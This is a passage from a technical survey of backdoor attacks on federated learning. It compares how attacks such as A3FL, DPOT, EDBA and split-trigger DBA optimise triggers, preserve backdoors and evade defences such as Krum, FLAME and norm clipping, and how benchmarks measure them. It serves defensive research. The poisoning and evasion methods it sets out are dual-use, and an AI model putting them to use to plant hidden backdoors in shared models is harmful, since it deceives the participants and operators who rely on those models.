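The gain of 15 to 35 points under Multi-Krum therefore comes from SABLE's separation term, distance penalty, masking and possibly a heavier backdoor weight, and how much each contributes is unknown. A fair test of the separation term would add it alone to the baseline and compare the result with a baseline that gives triggered images the same weight.

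### Other losses that act on features

Before SABLE, *Chameleon* (Dai and Li, 2023) used feature separation to make backdoors last longer after the attacker leaves. Dai and Li inserted a backdoor that made the model classify cars in front of striped walls as birds. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed images of other cars from the honest clients' data, and faded sooner when they removed images of birds. They explain that the model represents the poisoned cars much like ordinary ones, so honest training on cars undoes the backdoor, while honest training on birds helps preserve it.

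Their attack trains in two stages. First, a contrastive loss pulls images with the same label together in feature space and pushes images with different labels apart. Since the poisoned car images are labelled "bird", their features move away from those of clean cars and towards those of birds. The client then freezes the layers that produce these features and trains only the last layer with cross-entropy. SABLE's separation term includes the push away from the clean image, but not the pull towards the target class.

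Dai and Li measured how many rounds a backdoor stayed above 50% accuracy after the attack ended. With norm clipping, a backdoor for bicycles on a black background lasted 661 rounds with the contrastive loss, 133 with ordinary training on poisoned data and 112 with *Neurotoxin*. When the server also used Krum, these figures fell to 72, 57 and 53. With FLAME instead of Krum, they were 102, 17 and 30. The contrastive loss therefore seems to make a backdoor last longer, but Krum removed most of the advantage.

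Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPA* that ordinary backdoor training leaves triggered images in a separate cluster in feature space, which makes the attack easier to detect. Their malicious client instead moves the features of triggered images into the target class's cluster. This conflicts with SABLE's approach less than it seems to, because when a triggered photo's features move into the "black hair" cluster, they also move away from those of its clean, grey-haired version. The objection applies to a loss that rewards moving triggered features away from clean ones without controlling the direction they move in.

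Their experiments give little evidence that feature losses strengthen an attack on their own. One attacker among 100 clients took part about ten times shortly before training ended. On CIFAR-10 with no defence, ordinary backdoor training reached an ASR of 67.0%, *Chameleon* 48.8% and *SPA* 99.9%. But *SPA* also optimises its trigger, and without that step it reached 68.1%, about the same as ordinary training, with main-task accuracy three points lower. *Chameleon*'s ASR also fell quickly in their durability test, contrary to what Dai and Li found. The two groups used different attack schedules, which may explain some of the disagreement.

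The choice of distance measure made a clear difference. Zhu and colleagues kept the rest of *SPA* the same and tried four measures of how far triggered features were from the target class. ASR was 69.4% with Kullback–Leibler divergence, 88.8% with a norm-based distance, 94.6% with cosine similarity and 99.9% with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares whole groups of features along random directions. Main-task accuracy was also highest with the sliced Wasserstein distance, at 92.6%, and lowest with Kullback–Leibler divergence, at 87.7%. This comparison isolates one part of the loss, but in an attack that uses an optimised trigger.

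### An independent test of SABLE

Only one other group appears to have tested SABLE, in *CACTUS* (Feng and Stiller, 2026). Averaged over nine aggregation rules, SABLE's ASR was lower on all four tasks than that of the BadNets baseline, which uses ordinary patch-style poisoning. In these tests, ten clients, three of them malicious, exchanged models directly, without a server.

| Task | BadNets | SABLE |
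| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoken commands | 1.41% | 0.44% |
| Reddit post titles | 75.57% | 65.95% |
| Malware detection from device data | 23.22% | 16.10% |
| Hair colour in CelebA | 5.62% | 4.91% |

The conditions were very different from those in *Beyond Corner Patches*. Training lasted only 20 rounds, the clients had similar data, and the attackers put triggers only on examples that already belonged to the target class. This last difference may work against SABLE, because both images in a pair then have the target label, and the separation term may push the triggered one away from the target class. The results therefore show that SABLE's loss isn't always better than ordinary poisoning, but they don't refute its gains in the original setting.

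Feng and Stiller also tested their own attack on spoken commands with each malicious update limited to 1.25 times the length of a clean one. The limit raised ASR under Krum from 0.46% to 34.10%, but under each of the other eight rules, ASR fell to 0.70% or less. Keeping an update close to honest models can get it accepted but leave too little of the backdoor in it to have much effect.

### The colour of the trigger

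*Color Matters*, a follow-up by the SABLE researchers, helps check how large these effects are. It used black and white versions of sunglasses and face masks as triggers on CelebA, with two of ten clients malicious. In one setting the attackers used cross-entropy alone against a server with no defence, and in the other they used SABLE against a server running Multi-Krum. The table gives ASR.

| Trigger and wrong answer | Cross-entropy, no defence: black | White | SABLE, Multi-Krum: black | White |
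| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask, black hair as blond | 84.7% | 91.7% | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Mask, blond hair as black | 99.9% | 91.3% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Sunglasses, black hair as blond | 87.9% | 94.1% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| Sunglasses, blond hair as black | 96.6% | 93.0% | 97.7% | 94.9% |

The colour closer to the target hair colour always worked better. The paper reports an advantage of about 3 to 7 points, although the differences in its table range from 2.8 to 14.3. The largest comes from the black mask under SABLE and Multi-Krum, where ASR had a standard deviation of 35 points. Changing the colour usually made at least as much difference as switching from relabelling to SABLE did under plain averaging. Some of the colour effect might exist without any attack, since even a clean model could be more likely to predict blond hair above a white mask, and the study has no clean-model control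 to test this.

Comparing the two settings can't isolate the effect of SABLE's loss, because the defence changes too. Their average ASRs are almost the same, at 92.4% and 91.6%, which could mean either that SABLE overcame a strong defence or that Multi-Krum would have done little against plain relabelling anyway. *Beyond Corner Patches* reports all four combinations of loss and defence. With ResNet-18, ASR was 77.2% for relabelling under plain averaging and 84.5% for SABLE under Multi-Krum, a difference of only 7 points. Relabelling under Multi-Krum reached 52.1%, so SABLE's advantage under the same defence was 32 points.

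### Which defences lowered attack success

FLAME was the most consistent defence against SABLE on faces. Compared with plain averaging, it lowered ASR from 81.3% to 59.8% with ResNet-18 and from 91.7% to 80.2% with VGG-16. When only the six honest clients trained, FLAME reduced accuracy by 0.3 points with ResNet-18 and 3.1 with VGG-16. On traffic signs, it reduced accuracy by 2.8 points and left ASR at 99.4%.

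With VGG-16, FilterFL lowered SABLE's ASR to 78.1% on faces and 90.0% on signs, but with ResNet-18, ASR on faces rose. FilterFL also sharply reduced accuracy on signs, which was 78.9% even without attackers, compared with 96.8% under plain averaging.

Multi-Krum raised SABLE's ASR slightly on face images, possibly because rejecting honest updates gives accepted malicious ones more weight. Two malicious clients out of eight contribute 25% of a plain average, but 40% if the server keeps only five updates and both of theirs are among them. In a separate test with ten clients, when few were malicious, SABLE's ASR was higher under Multi-Krum than under plain averaging or the trimmed mean. With four malicious clients, it was 100% under all three rules.

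SABLE's extra terms slow training, which a server might also detect. On the same hardware, malicious clients took 1.3 to 2.7 times as long as honest ones, though an attacker with a faster machine could hide the delay.

Xu and colleagues propose BNGuard, a defence that uses the running mean and variance of signals passing through the first batch-normalisation layer, rather than distance and direction. The server divides the clients into two groups by these statistics and discards the smaller group. In a test with 100 clients and non-IID data, the attack with both penalties reached an ASR of almost 100% under Multi-Krum and FLAME, but only 9.8% under BNGuard. Main-task accuracy under BNGuard was 81.7%, compared with 81.9% under plain averaging. BNGuard detects poisoned images that differ sharply from ordinary ones, as digits do from photos. SABLE's edited photos may shift the statistics much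 less, and the standard VGG-16 has no batch-normalisation layers to inspect.

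## Losses that adapt the trigger: A3FL, DPOT and task distinction

Most of the attacks described so far fix the trigger in advance and change how the model learns it. An attacker can also use a loss to choose the trigger, by holding the shared model's parameters fixed and adjusting the trigger's pixels until the loss is low. The attacker then relabels data carrying that trigger and trains on it. Three attacks do this with different losses, and their papers give conflicting reasons why the backdoor should survive training by honest clients.

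### A3FL: a trigger that outlasts unlearning

A trigger that works on the malicious client's own model can fail on the shared one. *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) measured this gap on CIFAR-10 with five malicious clients out of 100. F3BA, an earlier attack that also optimises its trigger, immediately reached an ASR of 100% on the malicious client's model but stayed below 20% on the shared model for the first few rounds.

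A3FL looks for a trigger that would still work on a model trained to forget it. Let $x\oplus\delta$ be an image $x$ with trigger $\delta$ added, $y$ its correct label and $y^*$ the target label. Starting from the shared model $w_t$, the attacker trains a copy $w'_t$ to give triggered images their correct labels. It then chooses the trigger that minimises

$$\ell(x\oplus\delta,\,y^*;\,w_t) + \mu\,\ell(x\oplus\delta,\,y^*;\,w'_t)$$

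averaged over its own data, where $\ell$ is cross-entropy. The two steps alternate, so the copy keeps unlearning the latest trigger. The attacker can't see the honest clients' data or the server's rule, and $w'_t$ stands in for whatever they might do to the backdoor. It is a pessimistic stand-in, because honest clients don't have the trigger and can't train against it directly. The weight $\mu$ shrinks as the copy moves away from the shared model, since a copy that had forgotten the backdoor completely would make the trigger very hard to optimise.

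The malicious client then relabels a quarter of its data and trains with ordinary cross-entropy, using the same settings as the honest clients. The attack therefore uses the new loss only to optimize the trigger.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet (small photos in 200 classes) and FEMNIST. Between 1 and 20 of the 100 clients were malicious, and they attacked during the last 100 of 2,000 rounds. With norm clipping and a single malicious client, the attack reached an ASR of 99.75% on CIFAR-10, while four other attacks reached at most 13.9%. The test seems to have included images already in the target class, a tenth of the total, so 13.9% may be little better than no attack. Under plain averaging, main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.44% with the attack and 92.29% without it. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was 55.25% with the attack and 55.45% without it.

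Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested twelve defences, including Krum, FLAME and the rule that reverses disputed parameters, and A3FL had the highest ASR in most settings. When the server took the median of each parameter, A3FL was the only attack with an ASR above 80%. CRFL clips updates, adds noise and combines the votes of several noisy copies of the model. Strong noise lowered ASR, but it also reduced main-task accuracy from 90.25% to 67.33%.

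The backdoor also lasted after the malicious clients stopped attacking. With five malicious clients and norm clipping, ASR was still above 80% a thousand rounds later. Under the reversal rule it was 62.37%, while the ASR of every other attack had dropped below 50% in fewer than 150 rounds.

One test isolates the effect of the loss term that uses the unlearned copy. It used plain averaging and 20 malicious clients, and the table shows ASR after the attack ended.

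| Trigger chosen to work on | At the end | 500 rounds later | 1,000 rounds later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current model only | 100% | 93.35% | 69.01% |
| Current model and unlearned copy | 100% | 97.66% | 84.65% |

The extra term didn't raise the ASR while the attack was running, but raised it by almost 16 points a thousand rounds later. This is good evidence that the term slows forgetting, although the table gives no measure of variation between runs. A trigger fitted only to the current model still had an ASR of 69%, so the extra term can't account for most of the backdoor's durability. Optimising the trigger at all, or having so many attackers, probably matters more.

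A3FL doesn't seem to succeed by making its updates look ordinary either. In one run against Krum, the server picked A3FL's malicious updates only twice, less often than it picked those with fixed triggers. A3FL's ASR still rose quickly to 100% once the server had picked one.

### DPOT: a trigger fitted to the current model

DPOT, an attack by Zhang, Gong and Reiter, is designed to make malicious updates look ordinary without changing the training loss or the update. It picks a trigger that the current shared model already tends to classify as the target label, then relies on relabelling alone.

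This should work because the cross-entropy gradient for an example shrinks as the model gives its label a higher probability. If the attacker adjusts the patch until the model gives the target label a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.01, a poisoned example's pull drops from 0.99 to 0.1, the same as for a clean example at 0.9. In the earlier batch of 64 examples, 20 of them poisoned, the total pull then falls from 24.2 to 6.4, and the poisoned examples' share of it falls from 82% to 31%, which is also their share of the batch.

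Zhang, Gong and Reiter prove their version of the argument for linear regression. The squared error $(w\cdot x - y)^2$ has the gradient $2(w\cdot x-y)\,x$ with respect to the parameters $w$. If the trigger turns $x$ into an input $x'$ with $w\cdot x' = y^*$, the poisoned example has zero gradient and leaves the update unchanged. This is not guaranteed for a deep network, because its gradients also depend on how the trigger passes through the layers.

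DPOT's examples have small gradients because the model has little left to learn from them, whereas an outlier-suppressing loss shrinks the poisoned gradient by limiting the influence of examples the model hasn't learned. In a control without any poisoning, the fitted trigger alone had a substantial ASR. Part of DPOT's success therefore comes from the trigger acting as an adversarial example, an input altered to cause an error without changing the model, and no rule for combining updates can filter that out. Only the rise in ASR above this control measures the backdoor that poisoning put into the model.

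Zhang, Gong and Reiter report that DPOT undermined state-of-the-art defences using data poisoning alone. Their main tests had 5% malicious clients and covered nine defences. As the share of malicious clients grew, fixed triggers came to work about as well as DPOT's, which fits the earlier finding that relabelling is weak mainly when attackers are few. The malicious clients attacked in every round, so these results measure the backdoor's success during an attack and give little evidence of whether it survives afterwards.

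### Task distinction: making triggered outputs different

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, start from the opposite idea. They blame the weakness of earlier backdoors on the coupling between the backdoor task and the main task, which lets honest updates dilute the backdoor. Their attack, EDBA, looks for the trigger $T$ that makes the model's output on a triggered image as different as possible from its output on the clean one:

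$$\max_T \; d\big(f(x+T),\,f(x)\big)$$

Here $f$ gives the logits and $d$ is a distance based on the angle between the two sets of logits. The malicious client then trains its model on relabelled images, using cross-entropy plus a penalty on the model's distance from the shared model.

The paper calls this a min-max problem, but the combined formula doesn't match the procedure. In the formula, the model is trained to minimise the same quantity that the trigger is chosen to maximise. If that quantity is the distance between clean and triggered outputs, training would teach the model to ignore the trigger, as a defence does. The procedure instead uses one loss to choose the trigger and another to train the model.

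EDBA's trigger loss doesn't include the target label. Suppose a ten-class model gives the true class of a clean image a logit of 5 and every other class 0. The output that differs most in angle has a logit of −5 for the true class and 0 for the rest. This raises the target label's probability from about 0.006 to only 0.11, because nine classes share the probability that the true class loses. The poisoned example's pull is still 0.89, so the model has much more left to learn from it than from an example with a DPOT trigger at $p=0.9$.

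Wang, Wang and colleagues used four image datasets and two review datasets. In the text tasks, the triggers were fixed rare words, and the attack set only their positions. With 200 clients and one attacker in every tenth round for 200 rounds, backdoor accuracy reached 95.71% on non-IID CIFAR-10 and 90.87% on Tiny-ImageNet. The next table compares attacks on CIFAR-10, apparently with non-IID data and 25% malicious clients. Each cell gives main-task accuracy, then backdoor accuracy.

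| Server rule | Patch relabelling | A3FL | EDBA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 93.46% / 9.43% | 93.43% / 100% | 93.18% / 100% |
| Norm clipping | 93.49% / 3.03% | 93.91% / 99.95% | 93.54% / 99.75% |
| Krum | 43.79% / 22.76% | 85.07% / 100% | 89.98% / 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 93.23% / 5.67% | 92.52% / 100% | 93.38% / 100% |
| Median | 92.63% / 10.43% | 92.48% / 100% | 93.28% / 99.84% |
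| FLAME | 93.84% / 9.27% | 93.32% / 100% | 93.59% / 100% |
| FreqFed | 93.84% / 9.64% | 93.21% / 100% | 93.61% / 100% |

The text of the paper describes A3FL as inconsistent and easily weakened by FLAME or FreqFed, but in these results A3FL matches or slightly beats EDBA's backdoor accuracy everywhere. EDBA's only clear advantage is about five points of main-task accuracy under Krum.

The relabelling baseline also looks too weak. In *FedBAP*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with only 10% malicious clients, and patch relabelling reached an average ASR of 97.88% under plain averaging. The trigger and training settings differed, but a gap that large makes EDBA's advantage over relabelling hard to trust.

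To test durability, Wang, Wang and colleagues trained on non-IID CIFAR-10 with FLAME and removed the attackers after 400 rounds. They report that EDBA's backdoor stayed effective for more than 1,000 further rounds, while relabelling and *Neurotoxin* gradually declined. But the table puts relabelling at 9.27% under FLAME, which leaves little room for a decline, so the durability test must have used different conditions or measured a different run.

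### Agreement or separation

A small calculation helps to compare the two explanations. Let $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{backdoor}}$ be the gradients of the clean and backdoor losses with respect to the model's parameters. An honest client takes a step of size $\eta$ against the first gradient, which changes the backdoor loss by about

$$-\eta\; g_{\text{clean}}\cdot g_{\text{backdoor}}$$

If the product of the gradients is negative, honest training raises the backdoor loss and erases the backdoor. If it is zero, honest training does not affect the backdoor, which is the result separation would achieve. If it is positive, honest training strengthens the backdoor, as expected from the agreement argument.

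The clearest case for agreement between gradients comes from *Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024). They attack personalised federated learning, in which each honest client fine-tunes the shared model on its own clean data, which can also erase a backdoor. Their attack, PFedBA, chooses a trigger that lowers the backdoor loss and brings the backdoor gradient close to the main-task gradient. They report high ASR across ten personalisation methods on four datasets. However, a small distance between the gradients doesn't guarantee that they agree, because near convergence both may be tiny, and then the distance is small whichever way they point.

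One way to separate the backdoor from honest training is to store it in weights that honest clients rarely change, as *Neurotoxin* does. The paper explains forgetting with the example of a backdoor held in one weight, which any honest round may overwrite. If the chance of overwriting were the same in every round, it would have to be only 0.07% for the backdoor to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 rounds. Real backdoors are spread over many weights, but the figure suggests that this kind of separation would have to be nearly complete.

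EDBA is designed to separate the model's outputs on triggered and clean images. This is much weaker evidence about the gradients, because any successful backdoor, including DPOT's, gives those images different outputs. Wang, Wang and colleagues even argue that EDBA's updates resemble honest ones and that its triggers fit the model's internal features, and both claims seem to suggest agreement.

Measurements of internal features don't settle the matter either. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) found that the features of triggered and clean images were further apart under its attack, FCBA, than under the trigger-splitting attack of Xie and colleagues, and that FCBA's backdoor lasted longer. But the paper measured these distances on t-SNE plots, which reduce features to two dimensions and don't preserve distances reliably. The distance could also shrink because the model is forgetting the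 backdoor, which would make a large distance a result of durability rather than its cause.

According to Zhu and colleagues, a model that learns a fixed trigger as an independent task forms a simple, stable link between the trigger and the target label. Moving the trigger's features into the target class to make the backdoor stealthier also weakens it, because the two sets of features conflict. Optimising the trigger is meant to reduce that conflict.

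Dai and Li offer a way to combine the explanations. They call honest clients' images "interferers" if training on them undoes the backdoor and "facilitators" if they carry the target label and help to preserve it. *Chameleon*'s contrastive loss is designed to move the representations of poisoned images away from those of interferers and towards those of facilitators. Their tests with car and bird images support both parts of this design.

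None of these results shows which mechanism makes A3FL, DPOT or EDBA work. All three optimise the trigger on the current model, so any of them may beat a fixed patch for that reason alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that adding EDBA's trigger search to *Neurotoxin* gave higher and longer-lasting success, but this replaced a fixed patch with an optimised one. Adding it to A3FL also helped, which is more informative because A3FL's trigger was already optimised. However, they didn't measure whether the gradients became more separate. A decisive test would keep the trigger size, attackers and training loss the same, change only the loss that chooses the trigger, and track the product of the gradients after the attackers leave.

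### Defences and later tests

*FedBAP* tests whether honest clients can unlearn A3FL's trigger by training against a reconstructed trigger, as in FLIP. The server averages the clients' guesses about where the patch lies, and the defence strengthens the training when its effect fades. The table gives main-task accuracy, then average ASR, against A3FL with 10% malicious clients and non-IID data.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
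| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 86.18% / 100% | 78.95% / 100% | 58.36% / 100% |
| Krum | 45.10% / 10.42% | 36.10% / 31.88% | 26.64% / 1.31% |
| FLAME | 79.46% / 100% | 69.68% / 100% | 48.19% / 1.26% |
| FLIP | 85.75% / 100% | 78.38% / 100% | 58.23% / 100% |
| FedBAP | 89.29% / 2.40% | 86.32% / 2.78% | 63.05% / 2.55% |

A3FL's loss is designed to withstand training like FLIP's, which its unlearned copy imitates, and FLIP does fail against it. Against patch relabelling on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, however, FLIP cut ASR from 97.88% to 4.37%. FedBAP's success suggests that A3FL can withstand unlearning that is weak or badly aimed, but not stronger unlearning. In a test against patch relabelling, FedBAP without its adaptive strength left ASR at 97.28%. Placement mattered more than pattern in that test, since a random pattern in the right place reduced ASR to 2.25%, compared with 1.55%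 for an optimised one. A3FL changes its patch's pattern but keeps the patch in one corner, which may make it easy to counter once a defence finds the location.

FedBAP's gain in main-task accuracy might disappear if plain averaging ran for longer, because training lasted only 200 rounds and FedBAP gives clients extra training. With 40% malicious clients, Yan and colleagues needed a stronger setting to keep A3FL's backdoor from returning, and raising it further noticeably reduced accuracy.

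*Defending the Edge* (2025) instead detects malicious clients from their models' internal features, which vary unusually little. Its defence, FeRA, cut A3FL's backdoor accuracy from 92.47% to 1.26%, with main-task accuracy at 84.26%. Backdoor accuracy was still 91.85% under DeepSight, which groups updates by similarity, and 92.36% under the reversal rule. The paper explains that the network still represents A3FL's triggered images differently from real images of the target class. If so, fitting a trigger to the model's predictions doesn't make the features match.

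Tests by other groups also found A3FL weaker than the original results suggest. Dao and colleagues found that its official code allowed pixel values outside the valid range, and that correcting this weakened the attack significantly. In *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark in which clients exchange models without a central server, A3FL reached an ASR of at least 50% in 35% of the combinations of defence, dataset and data split. *Neurotoxin* did so in 21%, and IBA, which trains a network to generate its triggers, in 75%. FLAME held A3FL to at most 43.6% on CIFAR-10 and 36.4% on traffic signs, whereas EDBA's and FedBAP's experiments both measured 100% under FLAME on CIFAR-10.

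## Comparisons under one protocol: BackFed, the trigger-splitting study, and Hammer and Anvil

Papers report such different results for A3FL under FLAME that a gain of ten or twenty points for a new loss means little until we know what else differed between the experiments. Three recent studies help. Dao and colleagues ran many attacks under one set of conditions in *BackFed*. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) separated two causes that earlier comparisons had mixed in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). Fenaux and colleagues tested defences against an attacker with full information in *Hammer and Anvil*.

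### BackFed's common protocol

Dao and colleagues built BackFed because nearly every experimental setting varies between papers on federated backdoors, including how much clients' data differ, how often attackers take part and whether malicious clients share a dataset. They also found mistakes in published code. Most implementations add the trigger after normalising the image, but a real attacker can only change the image before that step.

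In the main image tests, 10% of clients are malicious, the server selects clients at random, and each malicious client poisons 20 of the 64 examples in every batch. The attack starts after the shared model has converged. It lasts 300 rounds and is followed by 300 rounds of honest training. On CIFAR-10 the server picks 10 of 100 clients per round, so one attacker takes part on average. On FEMNIST it picks 30 of 3,550, so the average is three attackers. The table gives ASR averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

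| Data and server rule | Fixed patch | Split patch | Rare inputs | A3FL | IBA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, plain averaging | 58.2% | 37.8% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | 82.6% | 42.3% | 57.3% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, norm clipping | 48.9% | 9.5% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Krum | 5.1% | 1.8% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, FLAME | 84.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% |
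| FEMNIST, plain averaging | 65.2% | 0.2% | 91.6% | 60.1% | 97.6% |
| FEMNIST, Krum | 0.2% | 0.1% | 96.5% | 3.4% | 100% |

IBA ranks first or ties for first in every row, but the order of the other attacks changes. Under plain averaging, A3FL beats a fixed patch by 39 points on CIFAR-10 but loses to it by five on FEMNIST, perhaps because small grey images leave less room to optimise a trigger. Attacks using rare inputs do worse than the patch on CIFAR-10 but much better on FEMNIST.

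IBA's lead comes partly from the trigger alone. On CIFAR-10, its ASR was as high as 60% before any client had poisoned the model, so its triggers also work as adversarial examples, as DPOT's do.

The benchmark also reports a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack for which ASR stays above 50%. Lifespan depends on the backdoor's strength as well as its durability. The attack with rare inputs peaked at 50.5% on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging, so its lifespan of zero is almost no evidence of how quickly the backdoor faded.

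Even under a common protocol, differences in server learning rate may confound the results. The trimmed mean, which is meant as a defence, raised the fixed patch's ASR from 58.2% to 82.6% but cut its lifespan from 263 rounds to 20. In a separate test, a higher server learning rate also raised the ASR and shortened the backdoor's lifespan. Dao and colleagues set this rate to 0.1 for the rules that use one. If the trimmed mean ran without that reduction, much of the difference may come from the learning rate rather than the trimming.

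The attack schedule can reverse the ranking of defences. In the single-shot tests, malicious clients take part in only one round and scale up their updates. On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean held the fixed patch to 0.8% in these tests, while Krum let it reach 75.8%. With repeated, unscaled attacks, the trimmed mean let it reach 82.6% and Krum held it to 5.1%. Krum reportedly fails in the single-shot case because it favours updates with near neighbours, and the scaled malicious updates are far from the honest ones but close to each other. On the handwriting data, though, Krum stopped the single-shot attack.

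Results can also differ widely between papers that use the same main settings. Foroughi and colleagues tested a patch trigger with the same dataset, network and client numbers as *BackFed*, and FLAME held ASR to 7%. In *BackFed*, FLAME detected only 11.5% of malicious updates, and ASR was 84.2%. The two papers differ in other ways, including the stage of training and possibly the share of poisoned data, and nobody has established which of these differences matter.

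In the benchmark, how well *Chameleon*'s contrastive loss and *Neurotoxin*'s masking preserved a backdoor depended on whether the malicious clients shared one dataset. With separate datasets, each attacker learns somewhat different features or masks different parameters, so their updates reinforce each other less. When the attackers in a paper's experiments share data, the durability attributed to the loss may therefore also require that sharing.

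### Splitting the trigger or adding attackers

The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) of Xie and colleagues splits a trigger into pieces and gives one to each malicious client, which trains on it with cross-entropy. The test images carry the whole trigger. In one experiment on handwritten digits, four malicious clients sent one scaled update each, in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. In the comparison run, a single attacker with the full trigger sent one scaled update in round 18. Fifty rounds later, ASR was 89% for the split trigger and 21% for the full one.

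Xie and colleagues matched the total number of altered pixels to within 4%, but not the number of attackers. The split attack delivered four malicious updates, while the whole-patch attack delivered one. When Dao and colleagues gave both attacks the same share of malicious clients, the split patch did worse than the whole one. They attributed this to random client selection, which meant the pieces no longer reached the server together.

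Lian and colleagues examined 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found none that separated the two changes by comparing a split trigger with a full trigger used by the same attackers. Of the 15 papers they examined that use DBA as a baseline, four do not report how many clients carried out the attack, and eight do not state whether the server selected those clients at random or the experiment forced their participation.

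#### The three arms

The trigger-splitting experiment has three main arms, which share the same clients, data and random selections. In the first, one attacker uses the full trigger; in the second, four attackers each use the full trigger; and in the third, the same four each use one piece of it. Earlier work lacked the second arm. Subtracting the first arm's result from the second's gives the effect of adding attackers, and subtracting the second's from the third's gives the effect of splitting the trigger.

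The server picks 10 of 100 clients per round, and the attack lasts 200 rounds. A single attacker therefore sends about 20 malicious updates, and four attackers send about 80 in total. The trigger is four thin bars close together in a corner of the image, and the attackers don't scale their updates. Each cell below gives ASR at the end of the attack, then after 100 rounds of honest training, averaged over five random seeds.

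| Data and network | One attacker, full trigger | Four attackers, full trigger | Four attackers, one piece each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5% / 17.2% | 87.0% / 53.2% | 86.4% / 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3% / 23.7% | 81.1% / 60.8% | 75.4% / 44.3% |
| Clothing, fully connected | 63.9% / 62.3% | 97.8% / 96.1% | 99.4% / 98.2% |
| Clothing, convolutional | 29.9% / 19.0% | 94.4% / 79.3% | 40.6% / 25.3% |
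| Digits, fully connected | 86.7% / 81.6% | 99.3% / 97.5% | 100% / 100% |
| Digits, convolutional | 41.5% / 18.4% | 92.0% / 67.3% | 36.0% / 29.0% |

In the first row, four attackers with the full trigger gain 35.5 points at the end of the attack, and splitting the trigger reduces that gain by 0.6 points. Someone who compares only the first and last columns sees that the distributed attack is 34.9 points stronger and may mistakenly credit the splitting.

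Across all 875 runs, which include extra datasets and a version with 14 attackers, adding attackers raised average ASR by 7.5 to 83.4 points, with an increase in every seed. When both arms were tuned equally, splitting the trigger changed ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points.

Lian and colleagues also reproduced the scaled, staggered version of DBA on CIFAR-10. Compared with a single attacker who sent one update, the split trigger kept 8.5 points more ASR a hundred rounds after the attack, which agrees with the original finding, and four attackers with the full trigger kept 22.8 points more. A single attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of those four attackers, so the number of malicious updates accounts for most of the benefit.

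The same problem affects FCBA, the attack from *Beyond Traditional Threats*, which gives overlapping combinations of trigger pieces to 14 clients. DBA uses four clients, so comparing the two attacks also changes the number of attackers. With 14 attackers in both arms, an FCBA-style split gained only 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 at the end of the attack and 9.1 points after 100 honest rounds. Increasing the number of full-trigger attackers from one to 14 had gained 48.7 and 58.2 points at the same two times.

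#### Tuning and layout

Unequal tuning caused the drop of more than 50 points that the table shows for splitting on the small convolutional networks. Lian and colleagues had chosen the number of local training passes by testing the full trigger, which already worked with two. Two passes were often too few for the split trigger. With six passes for both, splitting gained 1.7 points on digits and 0.8 on clothing at the end of the attack. The difference of four passes had produced a false effect larger than most improvements that attack papers report.

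The position of the pieces also matters. With CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, the split trigger in DBA's compact layout scored 9.6 points below the full trigger after the honest rounds. With the same bars in the four corners of the image, it scored 16.6 points above. Moving the bars hardly affected the full-trigger attack. In the corner layout, the split trigger also beat the full trigger in every seed with VGG-11, on grey CIFAR-10 images and on traffic signs. Moving the bars to the corners changes both their distance from each other and their distance from the edge, so the experiment can't show which is responsible.

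A model trained on separate pieces of a trigger mostly learns several triggers. Its ASR for the best single piece was typically 86% of its ASR for the full trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the full trigger. A defence test that uses only the full trigger could therefore miss a piece that still works. This did not happen with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. But in the corner layout, the split backdoor kept an ASR of 58.4% after this repair, compared with 35.4% for the full-trigger backdoor.

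On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust all lowered the split trigger's ASR to between 3.0% and 8.8%, further than they lowered the full trigger's. These figures come from a second set of runs, after the correction of an implementation that had passed batch-normalisation statistics through the defences along with the trained parameters. The correction raised the share of malicious updates that FLTrust accepted from about 26% to 60%.

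With only five seeds, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625 even when all five agree on the direction of an effect. Lian and colleagues treat the runs added after the main experiment, including those on layout, as exploratory. The effect of adding attackers is still reliable, because it appears in every seed of every configuration.

### Hammer and Anvil

Fenaux and colleagues give the attacker full knowledge of the server's rule and the honest updates. Starting from the unweighted two-part objective, they describe an attack by its deviation, the distance between the average honest and the average malicious update:

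$$\delta = \lVert \mathbb{E}[\bar\Delta_{\text{honest}}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar\Delta_{\text{malicious}}] \rVert$$

The theory divides defences into two types. Robust aggregation and outlier detection (the "anvil") stop attacks whose deviation is above some $\delta_1$. Fine-tuning on clean data (the "hammer") removes weakly embedded backdoors, those with a deviation below some $\delta_2$. An attacker facing both must keep the deviation between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that for some pairs of defences $\delta_2 \ge \delta_1$, so no such range exists.

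The conjecture is interesting only if the model remains useful, since a server could remove any backdoor by discarding the model. Two updates with deviations of the same length can contain different amounts of the backdoor, depending on their direction and the loss that produced them. A loss that fits more of the backdoor into a given length would lower $\delta_2$, so the thresholds depend on both the attack and the defence.

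#### The adaptive attacker

The attacker looks for the largest deviation the server will accept. Against norm clipping, it scales its update up to the norm limit. Against Krum, it searches the line between the honest average and its own backdoored model for the point furthest from the average that Krum would still select.

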